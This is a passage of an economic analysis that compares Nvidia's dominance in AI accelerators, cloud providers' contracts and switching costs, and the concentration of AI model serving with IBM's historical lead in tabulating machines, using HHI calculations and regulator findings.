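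## Is Nvidia's lead in AI chips held the way IBM held its lead?

Nvidia leads the market for AI accelerators by nearly as much as IBM led in tabulating machines, but its customers are far more powerful. IBM rented its machines to thousands of businesses, most of which had no more than one tabulating machine. About half the revenue from Nvidia's main AI chips from 2023 to 2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to the research group Epoch AI. All of them except Oracle also design their own accelerators.

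### How large is the lead?

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8 per cent, so hardware that cost it $10,000 sold, on average, for almost $40,000.

The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia has more than 80 per cent of the market for GPUs used in AI. That market excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do similar work but are not GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers those chips too, along with AMD's and Huawei's, and compares owners by computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips still provide most of the world's AI compute, though it estimates many of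 the quantities from company accounts and analysts' figures.

Nvidia's share of revenue for all accelerators is difficult to calculate because Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design. Revenue also exaggerates Nvidia's share of capacity. Suppose Nvidia and Google each make one equally powerful chip for $10,000, and Nvidia sells its chip for $40,000 while Google uses its own. Nvidia has all of the sales, 80 per cent of the spending and half of the capacity. The HHI is 10,000 by sales, 6,800 by spending and 5,000 by capacity.

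The published shares support only minimum values of the HHI. The last row covers the factories that make chips for Nvidia and its competitors.

| Market | Leading shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulating machines in use, US, 1935 | IBM 85.7% | about 7,550 |
| GPUs used for AI, 2025 | Nvidia over 80% | over 6,400 |
| All AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | Nvidia over 50% | over 2,500 |
| AI accelerators in China, 2025 | Nvidia 54%, Huawei 28% | over 3,700 |
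| Contracts to make the most advanced chips, 2024 | TSMC 90% | over 8,100 |

### Selling chips instead of renting them

Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after it delivers its products. The customer then owns the chips and can resell them or rent them out. IBM's customers could do this with their machines only after the 1956 decree.

Used chips protect buyers from high prices only if they can reasonably replace new ones. The OECD notes that chip designers release new accelerators every year or two, which can quickly make earlier ones redundant. By January 2026 the B300 chip brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the older H100 less than 10 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But these are shares of new sales, so they are weak evidence of the value of the H100s that customers already own.

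The shortage of chips probably supports that value for now. Nvidia told investors in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that its hardware was "fully utilized" in every cloud it supplied. An owner whose old chips are fully booked has little reason to sell them cheaply. Rental and resale prices could fall a long way once supply catches up, and would then better indicate how much used chips compete with new ones.

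Limited electricity also weakens the competition from used chips. A hypothetical data centre with 10 megawatts of power could run either old chips that earn $100 million a year or new ones that earn $300 million. If the new chips cost less than $200 million a year, the operator should buy them even if the old ones were free. A small shop in the 1930s with a second-hand sorter would not have faced this limit. But in a data centre with spare power, old chips are still worth running as long as they earn more than they cost to run.

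Nvidia may soon have a direct interest in the prices of used chips. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with large investors, who are to provide more than $500 billion over time for AI infrastructure. Nvidia may choose to support the resale value of the equipment in some projects. If a lender counted on recovering $40 million from used hardware and got $25 million, Nvidia might have to cover part of the difference. That would give it a reason to keep used prices high, as Waldman thought IBM had. Unlike IBM, Nvidia would not own the machines, so it could not scrap them to keep prices up.

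### Why it is hard to move software off Nvidia's chips

IBM's customers kept their records on cards that only IBM's machines could read. A trained AI model is easier to move, because any maker's accelerator can hold its weights. Nvidia says its chips run Google's Gemini, although Google has its own TPUs for that purpose. The software that does the arithmetic is harder to move.

Most developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the work into standard operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. CUDA is Nvidia's software for writing kernels, and it comes with large libraries of finished ones. A fast kernel divides its work among thousands of small processing units and uses the memory beside them well. The units and memory differ between chips, so engineers who switch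 to another maker have to replace the kernels, tune the new ones and check that the results still match, then repeat the tests with thousands of chips working together.

A developer who uses only standard operations can leave most of this work to the framework and the new chip maker, but a company that has written many of its own kernels has to do the work itself. Suppose the move costs $20 million and cuts spending on compute by a fifth. A company that spends $10 million a year on compute needs ten years to recover the cost, by which time it will have replaced the chips. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year needs about five weeks. So CUDA is a much greater obstacle for small customers than for large ones, if they have similar amounts of code to move.

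AI coding tools can reduce this fixed cost. They work well for kernels because a computer can automatically compare a new kernel's results and speed with the old one's. If the tools cut the cost in the example from $20 million to $2 million, the smaller company would recover it in a year. The savings on a complete move are still uncertain. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together, and finding them takes expensive machine time. Nvidia's engineers can use the same tools to improve CUDA.

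The OECD describes CUDA as essentially the industry standard, but it also attributes Nvidia's lead over AMD to an early start and strong performance. Making it easier to switch from CUDA would not remove those advantages.

In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia had told investors it could lose sales if developers ran open models mainly on competitors' hardware. As the platform's owner, it could make popular models run well on its own chips first. It would also have a reason to give less help to developers using other chips, though there is no evidence yet that it plans to.

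### Complete systems and scarce supply

Nvidia increasingly sells whole systems. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that combines 72 GPUs with other processors, memory and networking. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Cloud providers now have to compare networking, memory, cooling and software as well as chip speed (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so a competitor needs a good rack as well as a good chip.

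Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, as saying that about 1.5 million GPUs at a planned site in Ohio could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, presumably including its share of the rest of the system.

The chips in a rack constantly exchange data, so Nvidia can make the rack faster by designing its parts together. Selling those parts as one system is therefore not necessarily the kind of tying found in IBM's leases, which required customers to use IBM cards. As with IBM's cards, the answer depends partly on whether other firms' parts could work in the system if Nvidia gave those firms the necessary information.

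Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets some other companies' chips use its high-speed connections. Amazon is extending its use of the programme, according to Peddie. The programme makes Nvidia's systems more open than a sealed product, but Nvidia still controls the connection. Makers of disk drives for IBM computers similarly depended on IBM for information about its interfaces.

The shortage of chips gives Nvidia another kind of influence, because it has to decide which customers will wait. In August 2026 its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the following year, but Nvidia expected growth of only about 70 per cent because it could not get enough supply. A customer who fears a late delivery may avoid placing a large order with AMD, even if Nvidia has made no threat. IBM could put similar pressure on its customers because it owned the machines they used.

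There is little public evidence that Nvidia punishes customers who design their own chips. Google and Microsoft both do, yet Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were among the first five cloud providers with working Vera Rubin racks, according to Blackwood. The others were Oracle and two smaller companies, CoreWeave and Nebius. This doesn't rule out favouritism, because early access to a few racks is weak evidence of who will get the most chips later.

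Nvidia's sales are shifting towards smaller buyers. In the October quarter it sold $60.1 billion to hyperscale customers, its term for the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion to other data-centre customers. Sales to the second group had risen 195 per cent in a year, according to secwatch.observer. These figures imply that the hyperscale share of data-centre revenue fell from about 69 to 56 per cent. Most of the smaller customers cannot afford to design a competitive accelerator, so this growth makes Nvidia less dependent on the buyers most able to replace it.

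### Financing the customers

Nvidia also gives some of these customers financial help. According to its accounts, by July 2026 it held $99 billion of shares in other companies and had committed another $25 billion. Its holdings had been worth about $40 billion in January, although part of the increase came from rising share prices.

IBM's rentals were also a kind of customer finance, but Nvidia's investments give AI companies cash to buy chips outright. Critics call this circular financing because some of the money comes back to Nvidia as revenue. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a company that spends it all on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia's gross margin is 75 per cent, the hardware costs Nvidia $2.5 billion to supply. A competitor with a 50 per cent margin would spend $5 billion to supply the same value of hardware. A high margin therefore makes it cheaper to finance customers, which can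 help the leader stay ahead.

Nvidia has also promised to rent computing capacity from companies that buy its chips. The OECD describes an agreement that requires Nvidia to buy, through 2032, any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. In mid-2026 Nvidia introduced a wider scheme, with commitments of $36 billion that typically last six years. A cloud provider buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent some of the resulting capacity. The provider can take that capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price, and in some cases Nvidia receives a share of what that customer pays.

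These agreements bring Nvidia slightly closer to IBM's business model. Nvidia earns money when it sells the equipment and may earn more while customers use it. But Nvidia also takes on some of the risk it avoided by selling. If demand falls, it will have to pay for capacity that nobody else wants, much as CTR was left with a surplus of machines after the First World War.

The agreement most like IBM's card condition covers the site in Ohio, which will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. SB Energy is to build the data centres there and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. In exchange for the hardware restriction, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments. The site will have about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment in nine phases. The first phase should open in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028.

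The condition is valuable to Nvidia because chips wear out or become outdated long before a 20-year lease ends. Peddie quotes Kress as saying that each generation of hardware installed at the site could bring in $150 billion. At a 75 per cent gross margin, that would leave Nvidia about $112 billion, more than its maximum payment under the guarantee. But OpenAI would probably default when demand for AI was weak, so Nvidia might have to pay just as its sales were falling.

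This deal restricts OpenAI less than IBM's leases restricted IBM's customers. The condition covers one site, so OpenAI can use other chips elsewhere, and it receives a large guarantee in return. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of GPUs over several years, more than the Ohio site is due to hold. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if the project met certain targets. AMD, like Nvidia, is therefore offering customers more than hardware, though Nvidia has much more money to do so.

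### Customers that make their own chips

The largest buyers have a strong reason to design their own accelerators, because even a chip worse than Nvidia's could save them money. In the July quarter Nvidia sold $48.7 billion of hardware to hyperscale customers. If it earned its average margin on those sales, the customers paid about $36.5 billion more than the hardware's direct cost. Nvidia spent about $7.1 billion on research and development for all its products in the same quarter.

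Google has gone furthest in making its own AI chips. At the end of 2025 it held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and Epoch AI attributes this to Google's TPUs. The Census Bureau also built its own machines, but only for its own use, so Hollerith's company kept its other customers.

The OECD reported in 2025 that cloud companies' chips were typically available only through their own clouds. Outside customers can still rent Google's TPUs, which is more than the Census Bureau offered. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. That makes Google a real competitor to Nvidia for the business of large AI developers. But Google also needs TPUs for its own products, and customers that compete with Gemini have some reason not to depend entirely on Google.

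Amazon makes its own AI chips but still needs Nvidia's. It rents out its Trainium accelerators and has invested in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud its main partner for training models. Yet Amazon plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to Peddie. Many cloud customers have software written for CUDA, so Amazon needs Nvidia's chips to serve them. Trainium can still strengthen Amazon's position in negotiations with Nvidia, even if it never completely replaces Nvidia's chips.

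Independent designers have had more trouble. The OECD found that no start-up making specialist AI chips had gained a significant share of the market. One of them, Groq, licensed its technology to Nvidia, and at the end of January 2026 Nvidia still owed $3.9 billion under the agreement. The licence is not exclusive, so Groq can offer the technology to others, which makes the deal less restrictive than CTR's purchase of Peirce's patents in 1922. However, Nvidia also hired Groq's founder, as CTR hired Peirce.

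China is a different case because the US and Chinese governments have both limited Nvidia's sales there. The OECD cites an estimate that in 2025 Nvidia had 54 per cent of the Chinese market for AI accelerators and Huawei 28 per cent. The US has since allowed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but China restricted their sale. These shipments brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter, and Nvidia expected no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in the following two quarters.

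Huawei's growth in China is therefore weak evidence of whether it could win customers from Nvidia in an open market. Nvidia's absence also doesn't necessarily make the Chinese market less concentrated. If Nvidia's 54 per cent share went to the other suppliers in proportion to their 2025 shares, Huawei would have about 61 per cent. Huawei alone would contribute about 3,700 points to the HHI, as much as Huawei and Nvidia contributed together before.

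### The bottlenecks above Nvidia

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Like most other companies that design accelerators, it uses the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC's managers said in 2024 that its technology went into 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators. According to the OECD, TSMC has about 90 per cent of contracts for the most advanced chips. Samsung, the second-largest contract manufacturer, has sought orders for custom chips such as Google's.

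TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the extremely fine patterns on the latest chips, so the market for those machines has an HHI of 10,000. Three firms hold more than 60 per cent of the market for chip-design software, which cloud companies need to design their own accelerators.

After fabrication, the processor is packaged close to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix has more than half the market for this memory, and its main competitors are Samsung and Micron. A shortage of either packaging or memory can delay accelerators even when TSMC has made enough processors. The OECD says TSMC, Samsung and Intel are doing more of the advanced packaging themselves, which could leave separate packaging firms with mostly simpler chips.

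IBM made its own machines and cards, while Nvidia relies on outside suppliers. A cloud company that designs its own accelerator can avoid paying Nvidia's margin, but it still has to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity and memory.

Nvidia has placed large orders with these suppliers. Its commitments for supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Memory accounted for $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Another of its articles, *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, argues that these purchases effectively deny competitors enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers.

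The orders may be no larger than Nvidia needs. Its direct costs were about $29 billion in the October quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at that rate, or about two years if those costs rose by 70 per cent. Nvidia can also cancel or change some of the agreements before placing firm orders. But even if Nvidia is only trying to meet its own customers' demand, competitors may be unable to get enough memory.

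Nvidia's suppliers may also be able to take more of its profit. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent in the October quarter to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next, according to secwatch.observer. Expensive memory is probably part of the reason, though some of the fall may come from starting production of the complicated Vera Rubin racks.

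## Do cloud contracts hold customers the way IBM's leases did?

Cloud customers depend on rented machines, as IBM's customers did. But no cloud provider has anything like IBM's share of the tabulating market, and some customers can leave at a month's notice. Customers often stay because moving their software would be slow and expensive. That is closer to how IBM kept its computer customers after System/360 than to how its punched-card leases worked.

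### How concentrated is the cloud market?

Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks the industry, estimates that customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
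| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI, and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, with 3 and 2 per cent. CoreWeave and Salesforce also had 2 per cent each. Another twelve companies, one of them IBM, had about 1 per cent each. These shares give an HHI of:

26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358

Smaller firms share the remaining tenth of the market and would add fewer than 10 points. The total is less than a fifth of the 7,550 points for tabulating machines in 1935 and below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

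Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had revenue of $46 billion, about 27 per cent of the total. This is slightly more than Synergy's figure, presumably because Synergy leaves out some of what Amazon sells. IBM owned 85.7 per cent of the tabulating machines in use, but that share covers machines it had supplied over many years in one country, while Amazon's covers three months of worldwide sales.

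A worldwide figure can make regional markets look more competitive than they are. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined sales of processing, storage and other raw computing services in the UK and the European Economic Area. According to its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 per cent of those sales in 2024, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Even the low ends of these ranges give an HHI of 1,825, so this narrower market does count as highly concentrated.

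Cloud market shares also leave out companies' own computers. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* reports an estimate by Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, that cloud services ran 36 per cent of all computing workloads in 2025 and companies' own sites ran another 36 per cent. Including those computers would lower the HHI, as including adding machines would have done for IBM's market.

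Google comes third in cloud sales, with a 16 per cent share, but at the end of 2025 it held more AI compute than Amazon or Microsoft. Much of that compute is for its own products, so its share of sales may understate how much capacity it could rent out.

Analysts also disagree about market shares. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion, up 25% in Q3 2025* gives Amazon 32 per cent, three points more than Synergy. Advanced Television's *Research* gives Google 11 per cent for the same quarter, two points less than Synergy. These differences are about as large as the changes over the following year, though a trend within one firm's estimates is more reliable than a comparison between two firms' estimates.

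### Renting from Amazon and renting from IBM

A cloud customer rents machines that the provider owns and repairs. The customer can try a new service without buying equipment, which also made leases attractive to IBM's customers. It has no server to sell when it has finished, so no second-hand market develops between customers. The provider decides whether to rent the old server to someone else or scrap it.

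IBM benefited from this arrangement because it made the machines and refused to sell them. Amazon cannot stop Nvidia from selling accelerators to other companies. A customer that thinks Amazon charges too much for Nvidia's chips can rent the same chips from a competitor or, if large enough, buy its own. Chips that cloud companies design themselves are closer to IBM's machines, because a customer that wants Amazon's Trainium typically has to rent it from Amazon.

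Cloud contracts can be easier or harder to leave than IBM's leases were. Google's contract termination period is 30 days, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*, while the 1956 decree let IBM hold customers for a year and then require up to three months' notice. But the CMA's *Appendix M* treats three years as the typical length of a cloud contract, which is probably longer than most of IBM's leases.

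Cloud customers also have more software that works with several suppliers than IBM's customers did. The Linux operating system and Kubernetes, a free program that manages applications across many machines, run on any large provider's servers. After 1928, by contrast, Remington's machines could not read IBM's new cards.

### The cost of moving data

Most cloud providers charge egress fees, which customers pay to transfer data out. Microsoft lists prices for sending data over the public internet from its data centres in North America and Europe. The first 100 gigabytes each month are free, and the price per gigabyte then falls as the quantity rises. If a company moves 100 terabytes in one month, it pays:

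| Quantity | Price per gigabyte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 GB | free | $0 |
| Next 10,000 GB | $0.08 | $800 |
| Next 40,000 GB | $0.065 | $2,600 |
| Last 49,900 GB | $0.06 | $2,994 |
| Total: 100,000 GB | | $6,394 |

If an engineer costs $800 a day, the whole transfer costs about as much as eight days of their work. Copying a customer's records was a much bigger obstacle with punched cards. The hypothetical insurer with 500,000 policies needed 625 working days of clerks' time to move its file to another format. At 80 characters a card, that file holds at most 40 million characters, or about 0.04 gigabytes, and Microsoft would charge nothing to transfer that much data out of its cloud.

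The CMA estimated that UK customers would pay fees averaging less than 10 per cent of a year's cloud spending to move all their data once, or less than 5 per cent a year if they spread the fees over a three-year contract. The smallest customers would pay proportionately more. The estimates use list prices, so they overstate the cost for large customers who negotiate discounts. They may understate it for customers who have to run both clouds for a while and transfer some data more than once.

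In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft began to waive the fees departing customers pay to transfer their data out, in response to a new EU law. Customers had to apply first and finish the move within 60 days, and Microsoft gave the credit only after a customer cancelled all its subscriptions. The credits from Amazon and Google seem to cover only one transfer of the stored data. In 2026, Amazon and Microsoft extended the period to 180 days for UK customers and let them move a single service without closing their accounts, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

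The fees are a bigger problem for customers who want to use two clouds together. If the company in the example copied its 100 terabytes to another cloud every month, it would pay $76,728 a year at list price. One customer estimated that its fees for running across two clouds would be ten times its fees for switching, according to the CMA's *Appendix O*. Since September 2025, Microsoft has charged UK and EU customers no more than its own costs for these transfers on its standard network.

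### Software built for one provider

Adapting software is usually a larger obstacle to switching providers than the fees. Suppose an insurer builds its claims system on Amazon's cloud. It keeps the claims in a database that only Amazon offers, and uses Amazon's permission system to control who can open each file and another Amazon service to alert staff when a letter arrives. Microsoft offers similar services, but they take different commands and behave slightly differently. To switch, the insurer's engineers would have to rewrite every part that uses Amazon's services, check that nobody had gained access to the wrong files, and run the old and new systems side by side until the results matched.

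Research for the CMA found that customers cited technical problems more often than egress fees as a reason not to switch. One customer said the fees were not among its top five considerations and might not be in its top ten. The CMA collected this evidence before the providers began waiving fees for departing customers, so the fees should matter even less now.

Standard software reduces this work only for the parts of a system that use it. A company can run its application on Kubernetes and still depend on one provider's database and permissions. In November 2026 the CMA asked developers how they use Kubernetes and permission systems (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). This suggests the regulator thinks some of the difficulty remains.

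AI coding tools should make switching much easier, because they can rewrite the code that connects an application to a provider's services. The CMA expects them to reduce the engineering effort "at least to a degree". They help less with parts of a move that are hard to test automatically, such as finding out whether an old system has unrecorded users. If they make moving cheap, they will weaken the main obstacle to switching for many customers.

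### Discounts for committed spending

Providers commonly offer a discount to customers who promise to spend a certain amount. For example, a provider might take 10 per cent off if a customer uses $1 million of services a year at list prices, so the customer would pay $900,000. If the customer then moved $200,000 of that work to a competitor, it would lose the discount and pay the full $800,000 for the rest. The customer would save money only if the competitor charged less than $100,000, half the provider's list price.

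Losing the discount has the same effect on the customer as a surcharge. The work the customer leaves with the first provider would have cost $720,000 with the discount, so it pays 11 per cent more for that work. IBM's 15 per cent surcharge worked similarly, since it applied to all of an agency's machines.

A competitor that can take over all the work has an easier task, because it only has to charge less than $900,000. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bid for the whole contract, while a small company that sells only databases or accelerators usually cannot. The discounts are therefore more likely to hurt specialised firms than the other large providers.

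UK regulators reached different views of these discounts. Ofcom, the communications regulator, studied the market first, and its *Cloud services market study final report* expressed concern that the discounts encourage customers to use a single provider. The CMA found in 2025 that the discounts influence where customers place their work, but that they do not harm competition in their current form because providers can compete against them profitably.

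### Microsoft's software on other clouds

Many companies run Microsoft software such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database in the cloud. Microsoft sells this software to its own cloud customers and to Amazon and Google, which offer it on their clouds. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for it than it charges some of its own cloud customers. In most cases, customers who already own a licence cannot use it on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

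Suppose Microsoft rents out a server for $1,000 a month and charges $500 for the software on it. If Microsoft charges Amazon $600 for the same software, Amazon has to rent out its server for $900 to match the $1,500 total, even if it resells the software at no profit. Amazon could therefore lose the customer even if it runs its servers more efficiently than Microsoft.

This is the cloud term closest to IBM's surcharge on government-made cards. Both leave a competitor's product available but make it more expensive to use. But IBM used its position in machines to protect its card sales, whereas Microsoft's software gives it an advantage in renting out machines.

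The CMA found that customers use some of this software far more on Microsoft's cloud than on its competitors' clouds, at least partly because of the licence terms. Companies that like Microsoft's software might have preferred its cloud anyway, but the difference in price is direct evidence that the terms put competitors at a disadvantage. Even so, Google's worldwide share rose by three points over the past year while Microsoft's fell by one, probably because much of the new demand is for AI and does not involve Windows.

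### Reserving scarce accelerators

A company that trains large AI models may have to reserve accelerators for several years to be sure of getting enough. Suppose it commits to about $79 million by reserving 1,000 of them for three years at $3 an hour each. If the market price falls to $2 after one year, it will pay about $17.5 million more over the remaining two years than a new customer would. If the price rises to $4 instead, it will save the same amount.

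Such a reservation can bind a customer more tightly than IBM's leases did, because after the first year this company would still owe two more years of payments. But the company chose the long term partly to protect itself, and when the reservation ends it can move its models elsewhere, though not any software it wrote for one kind of chip.

Cloud customers have already committed to large future purchases. Omdia puts Amazon's backlog, the value of services ordered but not yet delivered, at $200 billion in September 2025, about six times Amazon's cloud revenue for that quarter. The backlog covers all kinds of cloud services, so it only loosely indicates how much accelerator capacity customers had reserved.

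### How often do customers switch?

Few cloud customers change provider completely. The CMA's *Appendix H* matched the names of customers who spent more than $1,000 a year with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It counted a customer as switching if it cut its spending with one provider by at least 85 per cent from one year to the next and raised its spending with the others by at least 60 per cent of the amount cut. Only 41 of 47,031 customers met this test for 2022. They moved about $9 million, or 0.13 per cent of total spending.

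This method misses some switching. A company that moved a third of its work each year for three years might not count as switching until the end, if at all. A company that moved half its work and stopped, or that moved to Oracle, would never count. The CMA acknowledged that its figures were probably too low and relied only on their general size. In its final decision, it put switching at less than 1 per cent of customers a year. But the data end in 2023, before AI tools could do much of the work of rewriting software.

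Microsoft and Amazon criticised the decision, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. Amazon had argued earlier that the regulator had no benchmark for deciding whether a rate of switching was high or low (AWS's response to the provisional decision). That is a fair objection, since satisfied customers also stay, and a low switching rate alone doesn't show how many customers wanted to leave.

Amazon's economists also argued that many customers use more than one cloud, especially when large customers are given more weight (AWS's economic submission). The regulator's data partly support them. In 2023, 7.5 per cent of customers used at least two of the three largest clouds, but they accounted for 40.8 per cent of spending, according to the CMA's *Appendix I*. Between 50 and 60 per cent of customers who spent more than $20 million a year used several clouds, compared with about 2 per cent of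 those who spent less than $10,000.

A second cloud makes it easier for a customer to threaten to leave, but customers with two clouds put about 80 per cent of their cloud spending into one of them. The CMA could not tell whether customers used the two clouds for related work. If a company runs its main business on Amazon and a subsidiary it bought uses Google, the company may find it as hard to move its main systems as a customer with only one cloud would.

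Profits are better evidence that providers have market power. The CMA found that Amazon's and Microsoft's returns had been well above their cost of capital for years. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of 39 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 35 per cent a year earlier, according to figures in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). It lost three points of market share over the same period. Strong demand for AI may explain some of the increase in profit margin, but customers' ability to leave evidently did not prevent it.

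Competition is much stronger for new work than for work that customers have already placed. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports cloud spending of $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so spending grew by $61 billion over the following year. Based on their market shares, Amazon gained about $12.7 billion of the new spending and Google about $13 billion, roughly a fifth each, although Amazon had started more than twice as large. Google could therefore catch up without persuading many of Amazon's customers to move existing work.

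This kind of competition will weaken if growth slows, because new customers and new projects will make up less of the market. It also depends on where customers want to run AI. Haranas quotes Matt Garman, the head of AWS, saying that customers want their AI close to their data and applications, most of which are already on AWS. If he is right, switching costs for old systems will also help Amazon win new AI work. So far, though, Amazon has lost share as AI has grown.

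### Specialised AI clouds

Some of the new competition comes from neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out accelerators. CoreWeave, the best known, went from almost no cloud revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in about two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its 2 per cent share in the third quarter of 2026 implies revenue of roughly $3.4 billion. Neoclouds' combined revenue passed $5 billion a quarter in mid-2025, three times the figure a year earlier (Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*).

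Companies that rent out only accelerators compete with Amazon for AI work but very little for the rest of its business. An insurer can't run its claims database on a service that provides only accelerators. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that accelerator rental had not yet much affected competition in other cloud services, partly because customers could not substitute one for the other.

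The CMA also found that accelerator rental had few customers, mostly AI developers. A neocloud that loses one of them may have to find new customers for a large part of its data centres. Amazon can absorb such a loss much more easily because it also rents ordinary servers to a huge number of businesses.

Debt increases the risk. Neoclouds often borrow to buy accelerators and repay the loans from rent. Suppose one borrows $800 million at 10 per cent interest and repays it in four equal annual payments of about $252 million. It collects $400 million a year in rent and spends $100 million on electricity and other running costs, which leaves $300 million for the loan payments. If rents fall by more than about 12 per cent, it can no longer make those payments.

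Neoclouds also depend heavily on Nvidia. Like the companies that leased out IBM's computers in the 1960s, their rental income can fall quickly when a better model appears. The government accused IBM of acting against those companies, whereas Nvidia supports CoreWeave, a neocloud, by agreeing to buy its unsold capacity. This support helps CoreWeave compete with Amazon, and CoreWeave's growth increases demand for Nvidia's chips.

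John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or sell to other companies, Haranas reports. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave at their current market shares, the worldwide HHI for cloud services would rise by 2 × 19 × 2 = 76 points. That increase is too small to trigger the US presumption against mergers, and the HHI would still be below 1,800. But if the agencies treated accelerator rental as a separate market, CoreWeave's share would be much larger than 2 per cent, and the same purchase might trigger the presumption.

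## Is the business of running AI models for customers concentrating?

A few large companies do most of the work of running AI models for customers, but none has kept its lead for long. OpenAI had half of all business use of these models at the end of 2023, but by the middle of 2025 its share had halved and Anthropic had overtaken it. The high cost of developing a leading model favours large sellers, but competition from models that anyone can download limits what they can charge.

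Model serving is two markets. In one, a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells access to a model whose weights it keeps secret, so customers can get the model only from the laboratory or a cloud provider it has authorized. In the other, companies host open-weight models, which their developers have published for others to run. An insurer that wants Anthropic's Claude has to accept Anthropic's price, but if an open-weight model is good enough, the insurer can compare several hosts or run the model on its own servers.

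### Shares by revenue and by usage

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the second (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, when its revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time*, 2026). The lead may not last, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Company totals also combine subscriptions with sales by the token, and this comparison leaves out Google, whose Gemini revenue is included in much larger figures.

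Surveys of business customers cover more sellers. In mid-2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) gave Anthropic 32 per cent of business use, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek 1. Those shares give an HHI of:

32² + 25² + 20² + 9² + 1² = 2,131

The firms that share the other 13 per cent would add at most 169 points. OpenAI's 50 per cent share alone contributed 2,500 points at the end of 2023, so the market had since become less concentrated, though it was still above the US threshold of 1,800.

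The survey measured use in working products, not spending. Menlo put Anthropic's share of spending at 40 per cent at the end of 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which notes that Menlo invests in Anthropic. Another venture capital firm, a16z, ran a survey at about the same time and put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 per cent. The two surveys can't both describe the whole market. The firms surveyed different customers, and a firm that invests in AI companies may know some companies' customers better than others'.

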